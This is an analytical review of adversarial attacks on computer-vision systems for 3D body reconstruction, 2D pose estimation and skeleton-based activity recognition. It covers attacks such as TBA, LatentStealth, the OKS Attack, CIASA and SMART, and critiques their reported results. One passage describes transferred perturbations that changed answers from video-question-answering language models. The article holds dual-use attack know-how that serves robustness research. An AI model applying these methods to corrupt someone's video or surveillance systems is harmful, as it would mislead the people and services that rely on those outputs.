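Newer 3D models often output a complete body instead of a skeleton. Many use SMPL-X, a body model introduced by Pavlakos and colleagues in 2019. It describes a person with 179 numbers. Of these, 159 set the posture, three for each of 53 joints (22 in the body, 15 in each hand and one in the jaw). Ten more describe the body's shape, and the last ten describe the facial expression. One function turns the numbers into a surface of thousands of points, and another computes the 3D joints from that surface. Researchers call estimating these numbers from an image expressive human pose and shape estimation, where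 "expressive" means including the hands and face.

The posture numbers are joint rotations, and rotating a joint moves every body part beyond it. If the shoulder's rotation is off by 20° and the wrist is 55 cm away, the wrist moves by about 19 cm, even though every bone keeps its length. An attacker can therefore displace a whole arm by changing the three numbers that describe the shoulder's rotation.

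Models are usually scored by the mean distance between the predicted and true surface points, here called the surface error. Researchers also report an aligned error, computed after rotating and rescaling the predicted body to fit the true one as closely as possible. If the predicted body has the right posture but faces the wrong way, the surface error is large and the aligned error is zero.

### The Tangible Attack

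In *Unveiling Hidden Vulnerabilities in Digital Human Generation via Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) presented the Tangible Attack (TBA), which they describe as the first attack designed for these models. Its perturbation is the sum of two patterns, each from a different image generator. The first generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and decodes the code into an image. Its inputs are random noise and visual features of the photograph. The second is ControlNet, an add-on that steers the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its inputs are the photograph and a text prompt for invisible noise on the person's torso.

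Both generators train for ten rounds to push the target model's output on the altered image $x'$ away from its output on the clean image $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}=-\sum_{k}\lVert F_k(x')-F_k(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $k$ runs over the pose, shape and expression parameters. Lowering this loss increases the difference. A second term penalises large pixel changes. The attack needs no annotations, because it compares two of the model's own predictions. Finally, projected gradient descent refines the combined pattern.

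Li and colleagues computed the perturbations using the gradients of SMPLer-X-H, the largest of four versions of the SMPLer-X model, and applied them to all four and to two other models, OSX and Hand4Whole. The table shows surface errors on UBody, a dataset of about a million images made for reconstructing the upper body.

| Model | Clean | Attacked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMPLer-X-H (source of the gradients) | 41 mm | 58 mm | 41% |
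| SMPLer-X-L | 43 mm | 58 mm | 35% |
| SMPLer-X-B | 51 mm | 70 mm | 38% |
| SMPLer-X-S | 57 mm | 79 mm | 38% |
| Hand4Whole | 103 mm | 128 mm | 24% |
| OSX | 86 mm | 90 mm | 4% |

Perturbations transfer well within the SMPLer-X family but hardly at all to OSX, so the claim that the attack works on any model that reconstructs the whole body in 3D is too strong. On 3DPW, a dataset of people filmed indoors and outdoors, the mean joint error rose by 9% to 26%.

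The elaborate generators are not clearly worth the effort. A single FGSM step raised the surface error of SMPLer-X-H by 56%, compared with 41% for TBA. TBA does transfer better to other models, since the FGSM perturbation raised the error of the smallest SMPLer-X by only 4%. The text prompt made little difference, as the error on SMPLer-X-H still rose by 40.7% without it.

Some of the damage may also come from ordinary image degradation. Li and colleagues describe the effect of random noise as negligible, but their strongest random noise raised the surface error from 41.2 to 47.2 mm. They acknowledge that TBA often leaves visible artefacts. One likely reason is that the refinement step limits how much the pattern can change from its already noisy starting point, but not how much the image can differ from the original.

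### LatentStealth

The same research group tried to fix the visibility problem with a second attack, described in *Black-box Adversaries from Latent Space* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025). They call it the Unnoticeable Black-box Attack in the 2025 version, which is the source of the figures below, and LatentStealth in the April 2026 revision.

The attack starts from a publicly available variational autoencoder, which needs no further training. The encoder turns the photograph into a code $z$ in what researchers call the latent space. The attack adds weak random noise to the code, decodes it with the decoder $G$, and takes the difference from the original image as its first perturbation:

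$$\hat z=z+\eta\,\epsilon,\qquad \Delta x=G(\hat z)-x.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\eta$ is its strength, set to 0.05. The idea is that small changes to the code alter meaningful features of the picture, to which the pose model may be more sensitive than to independent changes in single pixels. The paper derives the most damaging direction in the latent space, but the algorithm doesn't look for it. It draws the noise at random and does the rest of its search in the pixels:

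$$\Delta x\leftarrow\Delta x-\zeta\,\nabla_{\Delta x}\mathcal{L}.$$

The step size is $\zeta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the pose, shape and expression errors grow and rises with the mean squared pixel change. The standard attack makes three updates and queries the model once for each. Searching the latent space directly would require gradients through the decoder, and on SMPLer-X-H that variant ran out of memory on a 45 GB system.

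Li and colleagues tested the contribution of each stage on SMPLer-X-H, whose clean surface error is 41.2 mm. Latent noise alone raised the error to 47.7 mm, and three updates starting from random pixel noise raised it to 63.4 mm. The full attack, which starts from latent noise, raised it to 88.6 mm, so the latent start helps. The strength of the latent noise, $\eta$, hardly matters, since five times as much noise raised the error only to 92.8 mm. Li and colleagues suggest that the model is more sensitive to particular latent directions than to the size of the change. The autoencoder's imperfect copying of the photograph may also explain the small effect of noise strength. The first perturbation contains this copying error whatever the value of $\eta$, and a run with $\eta=0$ would show how much it contributes.

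The full attack increased the surface error of the six models by 37% (Hand4Whole) to 115% (SMPLer-X-H). Attacks with more updates did much more damage. On 3DPW, nine updates raised the mean joint error of SMPLer-X-H from 75 to 177 mm and that of SMPLer-X-S, the smallest version, from 83 to 146 mm, so the larger model was more accurate on clean images but less accurate under attack.

### Does the attack really need only the model's outputs?

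Li and colleagues describe an attacker who can submit a limited number of images through the model's public interface and see only the results. The update formula, however, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which an interface that returns only body parameters does not provide. An attacker can estimate this gradient by submitting many slightly different images, but that normally takes far more than one query per update.

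The loss also uses the true pose, shape and expression, which an outside attacker wouldn't have. The attacker could easily use the model's prediction on the clean image instead, as TBA does.

As described, LatentStealth is a white-box attack with three steps. Mroczek and Kepski attacked 2D models in a strict black-box setting, which is much harder, so their smaller effects are not evidence that 3D models are more vulnerable. LatentStealth could still work as a black-box attack if its perturbations transferred to other models.

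### How visible are the perturbations?

The next table compares how visible the attacks are on UBody and adds the surface error on SMPLer-X-H. ACA and DiffAttack are general-purpose attacks that use diffusion models, the type of image generator behind Stable Diffusion. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, and lower values mean the sets are more alike.

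| Attack | Surface error | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.8 mm | 46.7 dB | 0.98 | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| PGD | 60.1 mm | 40.8 dB | 0.92 | 0.23 | 7.2 |
| ACA | 46.3 mm | 29.0 dB | 0.99 | 0.01 | 11.3 |
| DiffAttack | 53.4 mm | 40.6 dB | 0.92 | 0.19 | 7.4 |
| TBA | 58.1 mm | 13.8 dB | 0.62 | 0.54 | 62.0 |
| LatentStealth | 88.6 mm | 47.2 dB | 0.98 | 0.10 | 1.9 |

LatentStealth does the most damage and has the best PSNR and FID, while ACA has better SSIM and LPIPS scores. LatentStealth's PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about one brightness level, far below the ε = 8 used in many 2D experiments. TBA's PSNR corresponds to a change of about 52 levels, yet TBA does no more harm to SMPLer-X-H than an FGSM perturbation of about one level.

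These averages don't rule out conspicuous spots, because the loss discourages large changes overall but the algorithm sets no limit for a single pixel.

The comparison means little for Hand4Whole because FGSM and PGD left its error on 3DPW unchanged to the second decimal place, which suggests that neither attack took effect.

### Success means something different in 3D

These 3D studies report average distances, which have no threshold as PCKh does, so any increase counts as some success. If a head is 20 cm long, the PCKh tolerance is 100 mm, and an average error of 89 mm falls within it. LatentStealth can therefore more than double the surface error, and many joints might still pass a 2D-style test. The 360 mm in the depth experiment is far outside the tolerance.

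Percentage increases can also mislead. LatentStealth adds almost the same surface error to OSX (48 mm) as to SMPLer-X-H (47 mm), but this is a 56% increase for OSX and a 115% increase for SMPLer-X-H, only because SMPLer-X-H starts from a lower error.

On SMPLer-X-H, the attack adds 47 mm to the surface error but only 19 mm to the aligned error. Much of the added error therefore comes from giving the body the wrong orientation or size, although alignment also removes part of the error from real changes in posture. Alignment can also hide an important error. If a model reconstructs a standing person as lying flat, with the limbs in the same positions relative to the body, the aligned error is zero.

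The attack affects the fingers much less than the body. On SMPLer-X-H, the hand error rises from 31 to 49 mm without alignment but only from 8.5 to 9.9 mm when each hand is aligned separately, so the attack mostly puts the hands in the wrong place and changes their shape less.

None of these studies makes a model output a chosen 3D posture. Shah and colleagues steered 2D skeletons towards selected poses, but their depth attack was untargeted. TBA and LatentStealth only push the parameters away from the clean prediction or the true values. A target would be easy to specify because SMPL-X already represents a posture as a list of numbers, and the attacker would then reduce the distance between the model's output and that list. How often this would work within a small budget is unknown, but the 2D results suggest it would take more steps than an untargeted attack.

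### The harms to avatars and live streams

Both papers by Li and colleagues are about digital humans, avatars that copy a real person's movements in live streams, games and virtual reality. Li and colleagues warn that attacks on live streams could cause broadcast incidents and damage someone's reputation. In virtual reality, they fear attackers could manipulate avatars or simulate harmful scenes, and they mention "virtual terrorism".

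A disrupted broadcast is the more plausible harm. An error that more than doubles could visibly distort an avatar, and some of TBA's example outputs no longer resemble a plausible human figure. But the attacker would have to alter the frames after the camera records them and before they reach the model, for instance by compromising the streaming software. Someone with that access might be able to disrupt the stream without an adversarial perturbation. An attack would also have to keep up with the video. LatentStealth's three updates per image take far less computation than a hundred, but the experiments used images from existing datasets, not a live stream.

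The evidence does not fully support the warning about harmful scenes. To make an avatar perform a particular gesture, an attacker would have to control its posture from frame to frame, but these attacks produce errors that the attacker does not choose.

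## Does a wrong skeleton change the activity a system reports?

A skeleton-based activity recogniser can't check the joints against an image, but a wrong skeleton doesn't always lead to a wrong label. A golf swing with one wrist slightly out of place still looks like a golf swing, and the recogniser combines evidence from many frames. Mroczek and Kepski measured how much errors in the skeleton affect the label. They altered the frames of sports videos from Penn Action, ran pose estimators on them and passed the skeletons to PoseC3D, Duan and colleagues' heatmap-based recogniser.

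In a top-down system, the error can start when the detector misses a person or draws a poor bounding box, or when the pose estimator misplaces joints inside a good crop. PoseC3D then classifies whatever skeletons it receives.

### How the OKS Attack searches for a perturbation

Mroczek and Kepski call their black-box method the OKS Attack. They adapted it from an attack on object trackers by Jia, Song and colleagues (2021), in *IoU Attack*, replacing the overlap between boxes with OKS. Each frame goes through these steps:

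1. The attacker runs the estimator on the clean frame and stores the skeleton as a reference.
2. The attacker makes a copy of the frame with strong Gaussian noise. Its skeleton usually has a low OKS against the reference, but the noise is too strong to use as it is, so the copy only gives the search a direction.
3. Starting from the current altered frame, the attacker draws 30 random candidate changes and rescales them so that all the resulting frames are equally far from the clean one.
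4. The attacker runs the estimator on each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest similarity score.
5. The attacker moves the chosen frame slightly further from the clean one and returns to step 3, for up to 15 rounds.

The rescaling in step 3 makes the comparison between candidates fair. If $I_t$ is the clean frame, $I_t^{(k)}$ the altered frame after $k$ rounds and $D$ the pixel distance between two images, every candidate change $\eta^j$ must satisfy

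$$D\big(I_t,\ I_t^{(k)}\big)=D\big(I_t,\ I_t^{(k)}+\eta^j\big).$$

The candidates are therefore all the same distance from the clean frame, so a lower OKS has to come from a better perturbation direction. Step 5 then increases this distance slightly.

The similarity score in step 4 combines two OKS values:

$$S^j=0.9\cdot\text{OKS}\big(P_t^0,P_t^j\big)+0.1\cdot\text{OKS}\big(P_{t-1}^0,P_t^j\big).$$

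Here $P_t^j$ is the skeleton from candidate $j$, $P_t^0$ is the clean skeleton in the same frame, and $P_{t-1}^0$ is the clean skeleton in the previous frame. Suppose candidate A has OKS values of 0.70 and 0.60, and candidate B has 0.71 and 0.40. A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.679, so the attacker keeps B. In most videos a person moves little between frames, so the two terms measure nearly the same thing and the second rarely changes which candidate the attacker keeps.

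The attacker starts each new frame from the previous frame's final perturbation, at 90% strength and with some smoothing. Mroczek and Kepski also cap the change to each pixel value at 10, apparently in ordinary brightness levels. The typical change is about 8 levels, so the attack uses most of the change allowed almost everywhere in the frame.

### What 902 queries per frame would take

With 15 rounds and 30 candidates per round, Mroczek and Kepski give the limit as

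$$2+2\times15\times30=902$$

runs of the estimator, or queries, per frame. Testing the candidates takes 450 of them. The paper doesn't break down the rest, but the doubling probably allows for trials of the step away from the clean frame, and the extra two are probably the clean frame and the noisy copy.

At 25 frames per second, the limit is 22,550 queries per second of video. An estimator that processes 100 images per second would need almost four minutes to run them, which is far too slow for a live feed.

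An attack may usually need far fewer queries than the limit. Jia and colleagues needed an average of 21 to 54 queries per frame, depending on the tracker, but Mroczek and Kepski don't report an average for pose estimators.

Access to the skeletons is a bigger obstacle than speed. The attacker needs them to compute OKS, but a system that reports only "running" or "falling" doesn't reveal them. The attacker would have to run a copy of the estimator, which would also provide gradients and make much stronger attacks possible. All four estimators in the experiment are publicly downloadable. The strict black-box setting best fits an online service that returns keypoints but keeps its model private.

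### How much accuracy the attack costs

The table shows how often PoseC3D classified the activity correctly. The last column divides the accuracy lost to random noise by the accuracy lost to an attack with the same perturbation budget.

| Pose estimator | Clean | OKS Attack | Random noise | Lost to attack (points) | Lost to noise (points) | Noise as share of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
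| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 72.9% | 78.1% | 6.2 | 1.0 | 16% |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.5% | 66.3% | 72.4% | 7.2 | 1.1 | 16% |
| YOLO-Pose M | 76.8% | 69.9% | 72.5% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| YOLO-Pose S | 71.7% | 57.9% | 65.3% | 13.9 | 6.4 | 46% |

For the two top-down systems, the search for a harmful direction causes most of the accuracy loss. For the YOLO-Pose models, random noise alone causes about half of it. YOLO-Pose S loses the most accuracy, but nearly half of that loss reflects its sensitivity to random noise more than the attack.

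To save computation, Mroczek and Kepski used a stratified random sample of 35% of the Penn Action test set. The sample was probably 375 videos, because the YOLO-Pose percentages all correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 375. If so, YOLO-Pose M gets 26 fewer videos right under attack and 16 fewer under noise, and some of that ten-video difference could be chance. The gap is more convincing for YOLO-Pose S, which gets 52 fewer right under attack and 24 fewer under noise.

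Accuracy understates how often the label changed, because a change from one wrong label to another leaves accuracy the same. Mroczek and Kepski don't give the share of changed labels, but it follows from their averages. For ResNet-50, the mean OKS on clean frames is 0.7361 over all videos, 0.6189 for those whose label changed under attack and 0.7633 for the others. The share of changed labels must then be

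$$\frac{0.7633-0.7361}{0.7633-0.6189}\approx 0.19.$$

The averages for the attacked frames give the same 19%. Since accuracy fell by only 6 points, at most about 12 or 13% of the videos can have gone from a right label to a wrong one. The other changes were from one wrong label to another or from a wrong label to the right one.

The same calculation for random noise gives about 11%. Noise changed more than half as many labels as the attack did, even though it lowered accuracy by only one point. PoseC3D's labels seem to be unstable on many of these videos even without an attack.

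One likely reason is that PoseC3D was not trained on Penn Action. Mroczek and Kepski took a ready-made model and mapped its labels to the 15 Penn Action classes. It misclassified more than a fifth of the clean videos and probably had low confidence on many others. The predictions of a recogniser trained on the dataset might change less often, which Mroczek and Kepski suggest testing in future work.

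### Bad skeletons before the attack

The videos whose label changed had worse skeletons to begin with. Their clean OKS was 0.62 with ResNet-50 and 0.47 with MobileNetV2, compared with 0.76 for the other videos with either model.

Mroczek and Kepski also say that the attack degraded the skeletons substantially more in the videos whose label changed. This is true of ResNet-50, where OKS fell by 0.20 in those videos and by 0.12 in the rest. With MobileNetV2, the absolute drop was slightly smaller in the videos whose label changed (0.12, compared with 0.13 in the rest). For MobileNetV2, the quality of the clean skeleton is a better predictor of label changes than the damage the attack adds.

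Ordinary pose errors also lead to wrong labels. *Enhancing Skeleton Based Action Recognition in Real World Scenarios* (2024) describes training recognisers on skeletons with realistic errors, such as those a pose estimator makes in difficult footage. This raised accuracy on UAV-Human, a dataset filmed from drones, by up to 4.63 points. The gain is of the same order as the losses from random noise in the table, which suggests that recognisers are vulnerable partly because they are trained on skeletons that are too clean.

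The drop in OKS also doesn't predict the drop in accuracy when the estimators differ in design. MobileNetV2 had the largest OKS drop of the four, yet YOLO-Pose S lost almost twice as many points of accuracy. A possible explanation is that a missing skeleton does less harm than a wrong one. A misplaced skeleton gives PoseC3D false evidence, while an empty frame gives it none, and the frames around it may still show the movement. The two top-down systems lost many more detections under attack, but Mroczek and Kepski don't give those counts for YOLO-Pose, so the explanation remains a guess.

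### How much of the damage comes through the detector?

Giving the pose network the true person boxes removed about 69% of the OKS drop for ResNet-50 and 52% for MobileNetV2, so more than half of each drop came through the detector. MobileNetV2's pose network is weaker under attack, so the true boxes help it less.

The attack does not explicitly target the detector. But if a missing skeleton counts as an OKS of 0, which would be the natural choice, the search would favour any candidate that hides the person from the detector over every candidate that only displaces joints.

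Mroczek and Kepski report this breakdown only for OKS, so nobody knows how much of the lost accuracy came through the detector. If empty frames affect the label less than misplaced joints do, the detector could account for well under 69% of the wrong labels.

When the detector found several people in the full-system experiment, Mroczek and Kepski used the true box to pick the right one. A deployed system would have to choose without that box, and a perturbation that made it follow a bystander could change the activity label without moving any of the original person's estimated joints.

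A person with no access to the video can also hide from a detector. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* describes printed T-shirts that fooled the YOLOv2 detector 74% of the time in digital tests and 57% in physical ones.

### Attacking the label through the skeleton

The OKS Attack pushes the skeleton away from the clean one in any direction that works. The label changes only as a side effect, so the attacker can't choose the new label. To choose it, the attacker would need feedback from the recogniser as well as the estimator, or a sequence of target skeletons that the recogniser is known to give the desired label.

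An attacker with white-box access to both models can compute how each pixel affects the label without using OKS. Park, Wang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with *SkeletonVis*, a tool for visualising attacks. Their system detects 17 joints in each frame with Keypoint R-CNN and passes them to ST-GCN, the graph-based recogniser. They attacked the two models together, using the fast gradient sign method to alter a clip of a person doing a lunge, and the system labelled the altered clip "exercising with exercise ball".

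The tool also shows the skeleton's left foot appearing in unexpected places and jumping from one frame to the next, which produces a spike in the average distance that joints travel between frames. The jumping foot probably resembles a fast movement in the input to ST-GCN.

Park and colleagues present one clip, with no accuracy figures and no comparison with random noise. The clip shows that a single gradient step on the pixels can change a skeleton-based label, but not how often this happens. The white-box attacks on single images displaced nearly all the joints, so a white-box attack on every frame would probably lower activity accuracy much more than the OKS Attack did, though neither study tests this.

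*Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2019) alters the skeleton first, then uses computer graphics to make a video of the altered movement.

### Attacks on recognisers that take the video directly

Many activity recognisers work on video frames without first extracting a skeleton. An attacker can target the activity label directly, but the search space is large. A clip of 16 colour frames at 112 × 112 pixels has 602,112 values, about three times as many as the input of an hourglass network.

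An attacker without gradients can need thousands of queries to search such a space, and much of the research tries to reduce that number. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) presented what it calls the first framework for attacking video recognisers through queries alone. The attacker starts with a perturbation transferred from another model, then corrects it in blocks instead of value by value. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) limits the changes to selected frames and regions, which saves more than 28% of the queries in untargeted attacks. *TenAd* (2025) restricts the perturbation to a low-rank form, which leaves the attacker far fewer numbers to search for.

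In *FeatureFool*, Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five black-box attacks on two older recognisers, C3D and I3D. Each test used 100 videos that the recogniser had labelled correctly. The ranges below cover both recognisers and three datasets.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries per video | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 52–62% | 1 | 4–6 dB |
| Adv-watermark | 49–61% | 346–769 | 10–12 dB |
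| PatchAttack | 52–71% | 4,625–6,524 | 6–8 dB |
| BSC | 70–76% | 3,017–5,103 | 15–18 dB |
| FeatureFool | 70–74% | 0 | 29–30 dB |

A PSNR of 6 dB corresponds to a typical change of 128 brightness levels, so most of these attacks are easy to see. FeatureFool does about as well as the best of them with much less distortion. The attacker takes the frame with the most motion from some other video, computes which of its features most affect a recogniser, and adds the resulting pattern to every frame of the target video. However, Tang and colleagues let the attacker compute the pattern on C3D or I3D, the same two designs they attack, so a zero-query attack on an unfamiliar recogniser might do worse. The comparison also doesn't include random noise.

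FeatureFool's distortion is close to that of the OKS Attack, but it changes the label of over 70% of correctly labelled videos. With ResNet-50, the OKS Attack can have done so in at most about 16%. The skeleton may explain this gap, because a perturbation has to move joints before it can affect a skeleton-based recogniser. But the attacks also had different aims, since FeatureFool disturbs the features that determine the label and the OKS Attack gets no feedback about the label. The recognisers and videos differed too. Finding out whether the skeleton helps would require attacking both kinds of recogniser on the same clips, with the same access.

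Attacks on video recognisers succeed nearly every time when the attacker can use the model's gradients. In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) tested 19 recognisers on 100 videos from Kinetics-400, a large collection of activity clips. At ε = 8, twenty steps of the iterative gradient sign method reduced average accuracy to 5.2%, with a success rate of 93%. Simple changes to the input before classification helped little, and the most effective one against this attack, rotating the frames, raised accuracy to 14%.

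Their success rates against individual recognisers look lower, from 49.5% for TAdaFormer to 76.9% for R(2+1)D. But these are averages over several attacks, including weak ones that succeed only about 10% of the time, so they understate what a strong attack can do. High accuracy on clean videos does not protect a recogniser. UniFormerV2 has the highest clean accuracy, 86.7%, but averages only 27.0% under attack. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that robustness depends mainly on how a recogniser combines evidence from different frames. This is still a hypothesis, because they tested only one trained model for most designs and the designs differ in many other ways.

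*Just One Moment* (2021) describes a white-box attack on three recognisers that changes only one frame of a clip, which is on screen for 33 or 40 milliseconds. It attributes the attack's success to the shortcuts that recognisers use to process time efficiently, which can give one frame a large influence on the label. Nobody seems to have tried changing the pixels of a single frame to attack a skeleton-based recogniser. One wrong skeleton among 48 might have less influence, depending on how the recogniser samples and weights its frames.

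### Perturbations made on a shared video backbone

Developers often build an activity recogniser on top of a backbone, a public video model that turns frames into features. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked such systems, treating their task and training data as unknown. They computed a perturbation, at ε = 8, that pushed the backbone's features away from those of the clean video, then gave the altered video to systems built on the same backbone.

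The main test was temporal action detection, which means naming each activity in a long video and finding when it starts and ends. In only four steps, the attack lowered ActionFormer's mean average precision from 50.4 to 0.12. ActionFormer uses the public backbone unchanged, so the attacker had the exact first stage of the system and only had to ruin the features that the later stages depend on. AdaTAD, which retrains the backbone for its task, fell from 53.2 to 4.1, or to 3.1 with a different version of the attack.

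One part of the attack makes the features of neighbouring frames less alike, on the theory that video models rely on smooth change over time. This made little difference. Averaged over the four detectors, precision was 1.42 without it and 1.23 with it. Most of the improvement over a standard attack came from a term that compares each clean frame's features with those of all the altered frames.

Lu and colleagues also attacked language models that answer questions about videos. On questions about which activity a video shows, the attack changed 57% to 76% of the correct answers from three open models. With ε doubled to 16, it changed 48.8% of the correct answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% of those from GPT-5 mini, two commercial models since replaced by newer versions. The attacker computed these perturbations on SigLIP, a public image encoder, without querying the commercial models.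 Lu and colleagues report no random-noise result for these two models, and in the PoseC3D experiment, noise alone changed about one label in nine.

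## What happens when the skeleton data are perturbed directly?

Pixel attacks affect the activity label only by producing a wrong skeleton. Other researchers perturb the joint coordinates directly, after a pose estimator or depth sensor has produced them and before they enter the recogniser.

An attacker could make such a change by breaking into the system and editing the skeleton coordinates, but the same access would let them replace the whole sequence with a recording of a harmless activity. A small perturbation is worth the effort only if somebody compares the skeletons with the video or checks them for strange movements.

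An attacker could also move slightly differently in front of the camera, without tampering with the system. In *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who kicks someone under a surveillance camera in a way that makes the recogniser report "drinking water". This requires no access to the data, but the attacker has to work out the right movement beforehand and then perform it.

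In both cases, the most effective methods need the recogniser's weights. Zheng and colleagues consider this realistic because recognition often runs on a local device, and an attacker could extract the model from a device of their own. The experiments mostly edit skeleton files from public datasets, so they directly test the attacker who can edit the data.

### Fewer numbers than an image, and stricter rules

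A skeleton in the NTU dataset has 25 joints with three coordinates each, or 75 numbers per frame. Other formats have about 100. The 24 bones between the NTU joints have fixed lengths, which leaves about 51 numbers free to vary. Elbows and knees also have a limited range of motion.

The advantage of a gradient sign perturbation over random noise grows with √n, where n is the number of values it can change. This factor is about 440 for an hourglass network's input but only about 9 for a single NTU skeleton. Over 60 frames, n grows to 4,500 and the factor to 67, so most attackers spread the perturbation over the whole sequence.

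The movement also has to stay believable from frame to frame. Suppose an attacker shifts a wrist by 1 cm in a recording with 30 frames per second. If the shift is the same in every frame, hardly anyone will notice. If it alternates between 1 cm left and 1 cm right, the wrist stays within 1 cm of its true position but visibly trembles, because the alternation adds an acceleration of 36 metres per second squared, almost four times that of gravity. Both perturbations have the same ε. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, therefore argue that the size of a perturbation does not reliably predict whether people will notice it.

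### CIASA's constraints

*Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* introduced the first attack on recognisers that treat the skeleton as a graph. It is called CIASA, for Constrained Iterative Attack for Skeleton Actions, and its main target is ST-GCN. The attacker chooses a false label and repeats three steps:

1. Move the joints slightly in the direction that lowers the loss for the false label.
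2. Clip the result so that no coordinate is more than ε from its original value.
3. Restore the bone lengths, starting at the base of the spine and working outwards.

If step 1 stretches an upper arm from 30 to 31 cm, step 3 pulls the elbow back by 1 cm along the bone and moves the forearm and hand with it.

The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIASA}}=\mathcal{L}_{pred}+\lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{smooth}+\mathcal{L}_{adv}).$$

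Here $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ measures how far the recogniser is from predicting the false label, and λ is 10. The smoothness term penalises each joint's acceleration, which for position $v_t$ in frame $t$ is $v_{t+1}+v_{t-1}-2v_t$. The printed formula sums the signed accelerations, which leaves only the last velocity minus the first, so it would hardly penalise trembling. The example sequences do become smoother, so the actual computation presumably uses the size of each acceleration.

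The last term comes from a second network, which learns to tell real skeletons from perturbed ones by the angles between their bones. CIASA also optimizes the perturbation so that this network classifies the skeleton as real, which discourages unnaturally bent limbs. The network processes one frame at a time, so it can detect unnatural postures but not unnatural movements.

The table shows how often CIASA produced the label that ST-GCN had rated least likely. The Kinetics skeletons are 2D estimates from OpenPose.

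| ε | Kinetics | NTU, people not seen in training | NTU, camera view not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 82.5% | 89.4% | 78.2% |
| 0.008 | 96.5% | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 0.012 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The physical size of these changes is uncertain. The paper equates an ε of 0.02 with a twentieth of the average skeleton's height, which would be 8 or 9 cm for an adult. But the Kinect measures in metres, and if the NTU files keep that unit, 0.02 is 2 cm. Metres are more plausible, because one version of the attack lets the feet move by 0.25, which would be more than a metre under the paper's conversion. If so, the perturbations of NTU skeletons in the table are between 4 and 12 mm along each axis.

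CIASA can also perturb only one of four groups of joints. With ε = 0.04, it still succeeded this way on 60% to 93% of the NTU sequences. In one example, it changes only the legs of a cheering person, by up to 0.01 at the hips, 0.05 at the knees, 0.15 at the ankles and 0.25 at the feet. ST-GCN then classifies the action as "kicking" with 96% confidence.

According to the paper, such a change is "semantically imperceptible" because people watching someone cheer look at the arms. This claim was not tested with viewers. If the feet do swing by as much as 25 cm, some viewers might think the person is kicking, which is how ST-GCN classifies the motion.

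### From the skeleton back to video

*Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* tested whether its perturbations would remain effective when skeletons were recovered from video. It used the version of the attack that allows large movements at the ends of the limbs, and rendered the perturbed skeletons with computer graphics as realistic people with varied clothes and backgrounds. VNect, a 3D pose estimator, then recovered skeletons from the rendered videos, and ST-GCN classified them.

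For 240 NTU sequences, accuracy was 53.3% on videos of the original skeletons and 38.9% on videos of the perturbed ones. ST-GCN scores 88.3% on the dataset's own skeletons, so rendering and re-estimating the skeletons lowered accuracy by 35 points, far more than the 14 points lost to the attack. The attacker also could no longer control which wrong label the model gave. In the paper's example, a throw was classified as "back pain", which was not the target label.

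The experiment shows that some of the attack's effect remains after the perturbed skeletons are converted to pixels. It doesn't show how much of that effect is adversarial, because there was no comparison with arbitrary leg movements of the same size. A recogniser trained without examples of people shuffling their feet while throwing might also fail on those.

### Matching the original motion

Penalising acceleration has a drawback that Wang and colleagues point out. A jump involves high accelerations, so a term that favours smooth movement also flattens the jump. Their own attack, SMART (Skeletal Motion Action Recognition Attack), instead compares the accelerations of the perturbed motion with those of the original. For an original motion $q$ and a perturbed one $\hat q$, it minimises

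$$\mathcal{L}=0.4\,\mathcal{L}_c+0.6\,\big(0.3\,l_{dyn}+0.7\,l_{bl}\big),$$

$$l_{dyn}=0.6\,\lVert q-\hat q\rVert^2+0.4\,\lVert \ddot q-\ddot{\hat q}\rVert^2.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_c$ rewards a wrong label, $l_{bl}$ penalises changes in bone length, and $\ddot q$ is the acceleration of the joints. A constant 1 cm shift of the wrist adds nothing to the acceleration term, while trembling adds a lot. The researchers also tried matching velocity and higher derivatives. Matching position, velocity and acceleration together constrained the attack too much, and the fourth derivative brought only small gains.

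They tested the attack on NTU and two smaller motion-capture datasets, HDM05 (2,337 sequences by five performers) and MHAD (659 sequences of 11 actions by 12 people). The table gives the attack's average success rates over five recognisers for three increasingly specific aims.

| Dataset | Any wrong label | True label outside the top five | Randomly chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDM05 | 98.8% | 86.9% | 80.2% |
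| MHAD | 96.7% | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| NTU | 97.9% | 94.2% | 89.7% |

MHAD has so few actions that it is hard to push the true one out of the top five. Some confusions are between activities that look nothing alike, such as standing up and putting on a shoe.

The SMART attack mostly moves joints that were already moving fast or accelerating. Wang and colleagues conclude that recognisers depend too heavily on those joints. Their evidence is correlational, but the correlations held across different actions. They found no consistent pattern in the groups of joints that the attack moved together.

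### What viewers noticed

Unlike CIASA's developers, Wang and colleagues tested their perturbations on people. They recruited 41 participants aged 18 to 37 for three studies, each using six-second clips of moving skeletons.

In one study, participants saw a motion and chose between its original label and the one the recogniser gave after the attack. They chose the original label 93% of the time, so the attack had rarely changed what the person seemed to be doing. This is the most important of the three results, because changing the recogniser's label means little if viewers agree with the new one.

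Another study compared versions of SMART with different penalties. Participants found the full version more natural than versions that penalized only distance or added just one of the other two terms. The full version's perturbations were larger on average than the distance-only version's, so a larger change can look more natural if it fits the motion.

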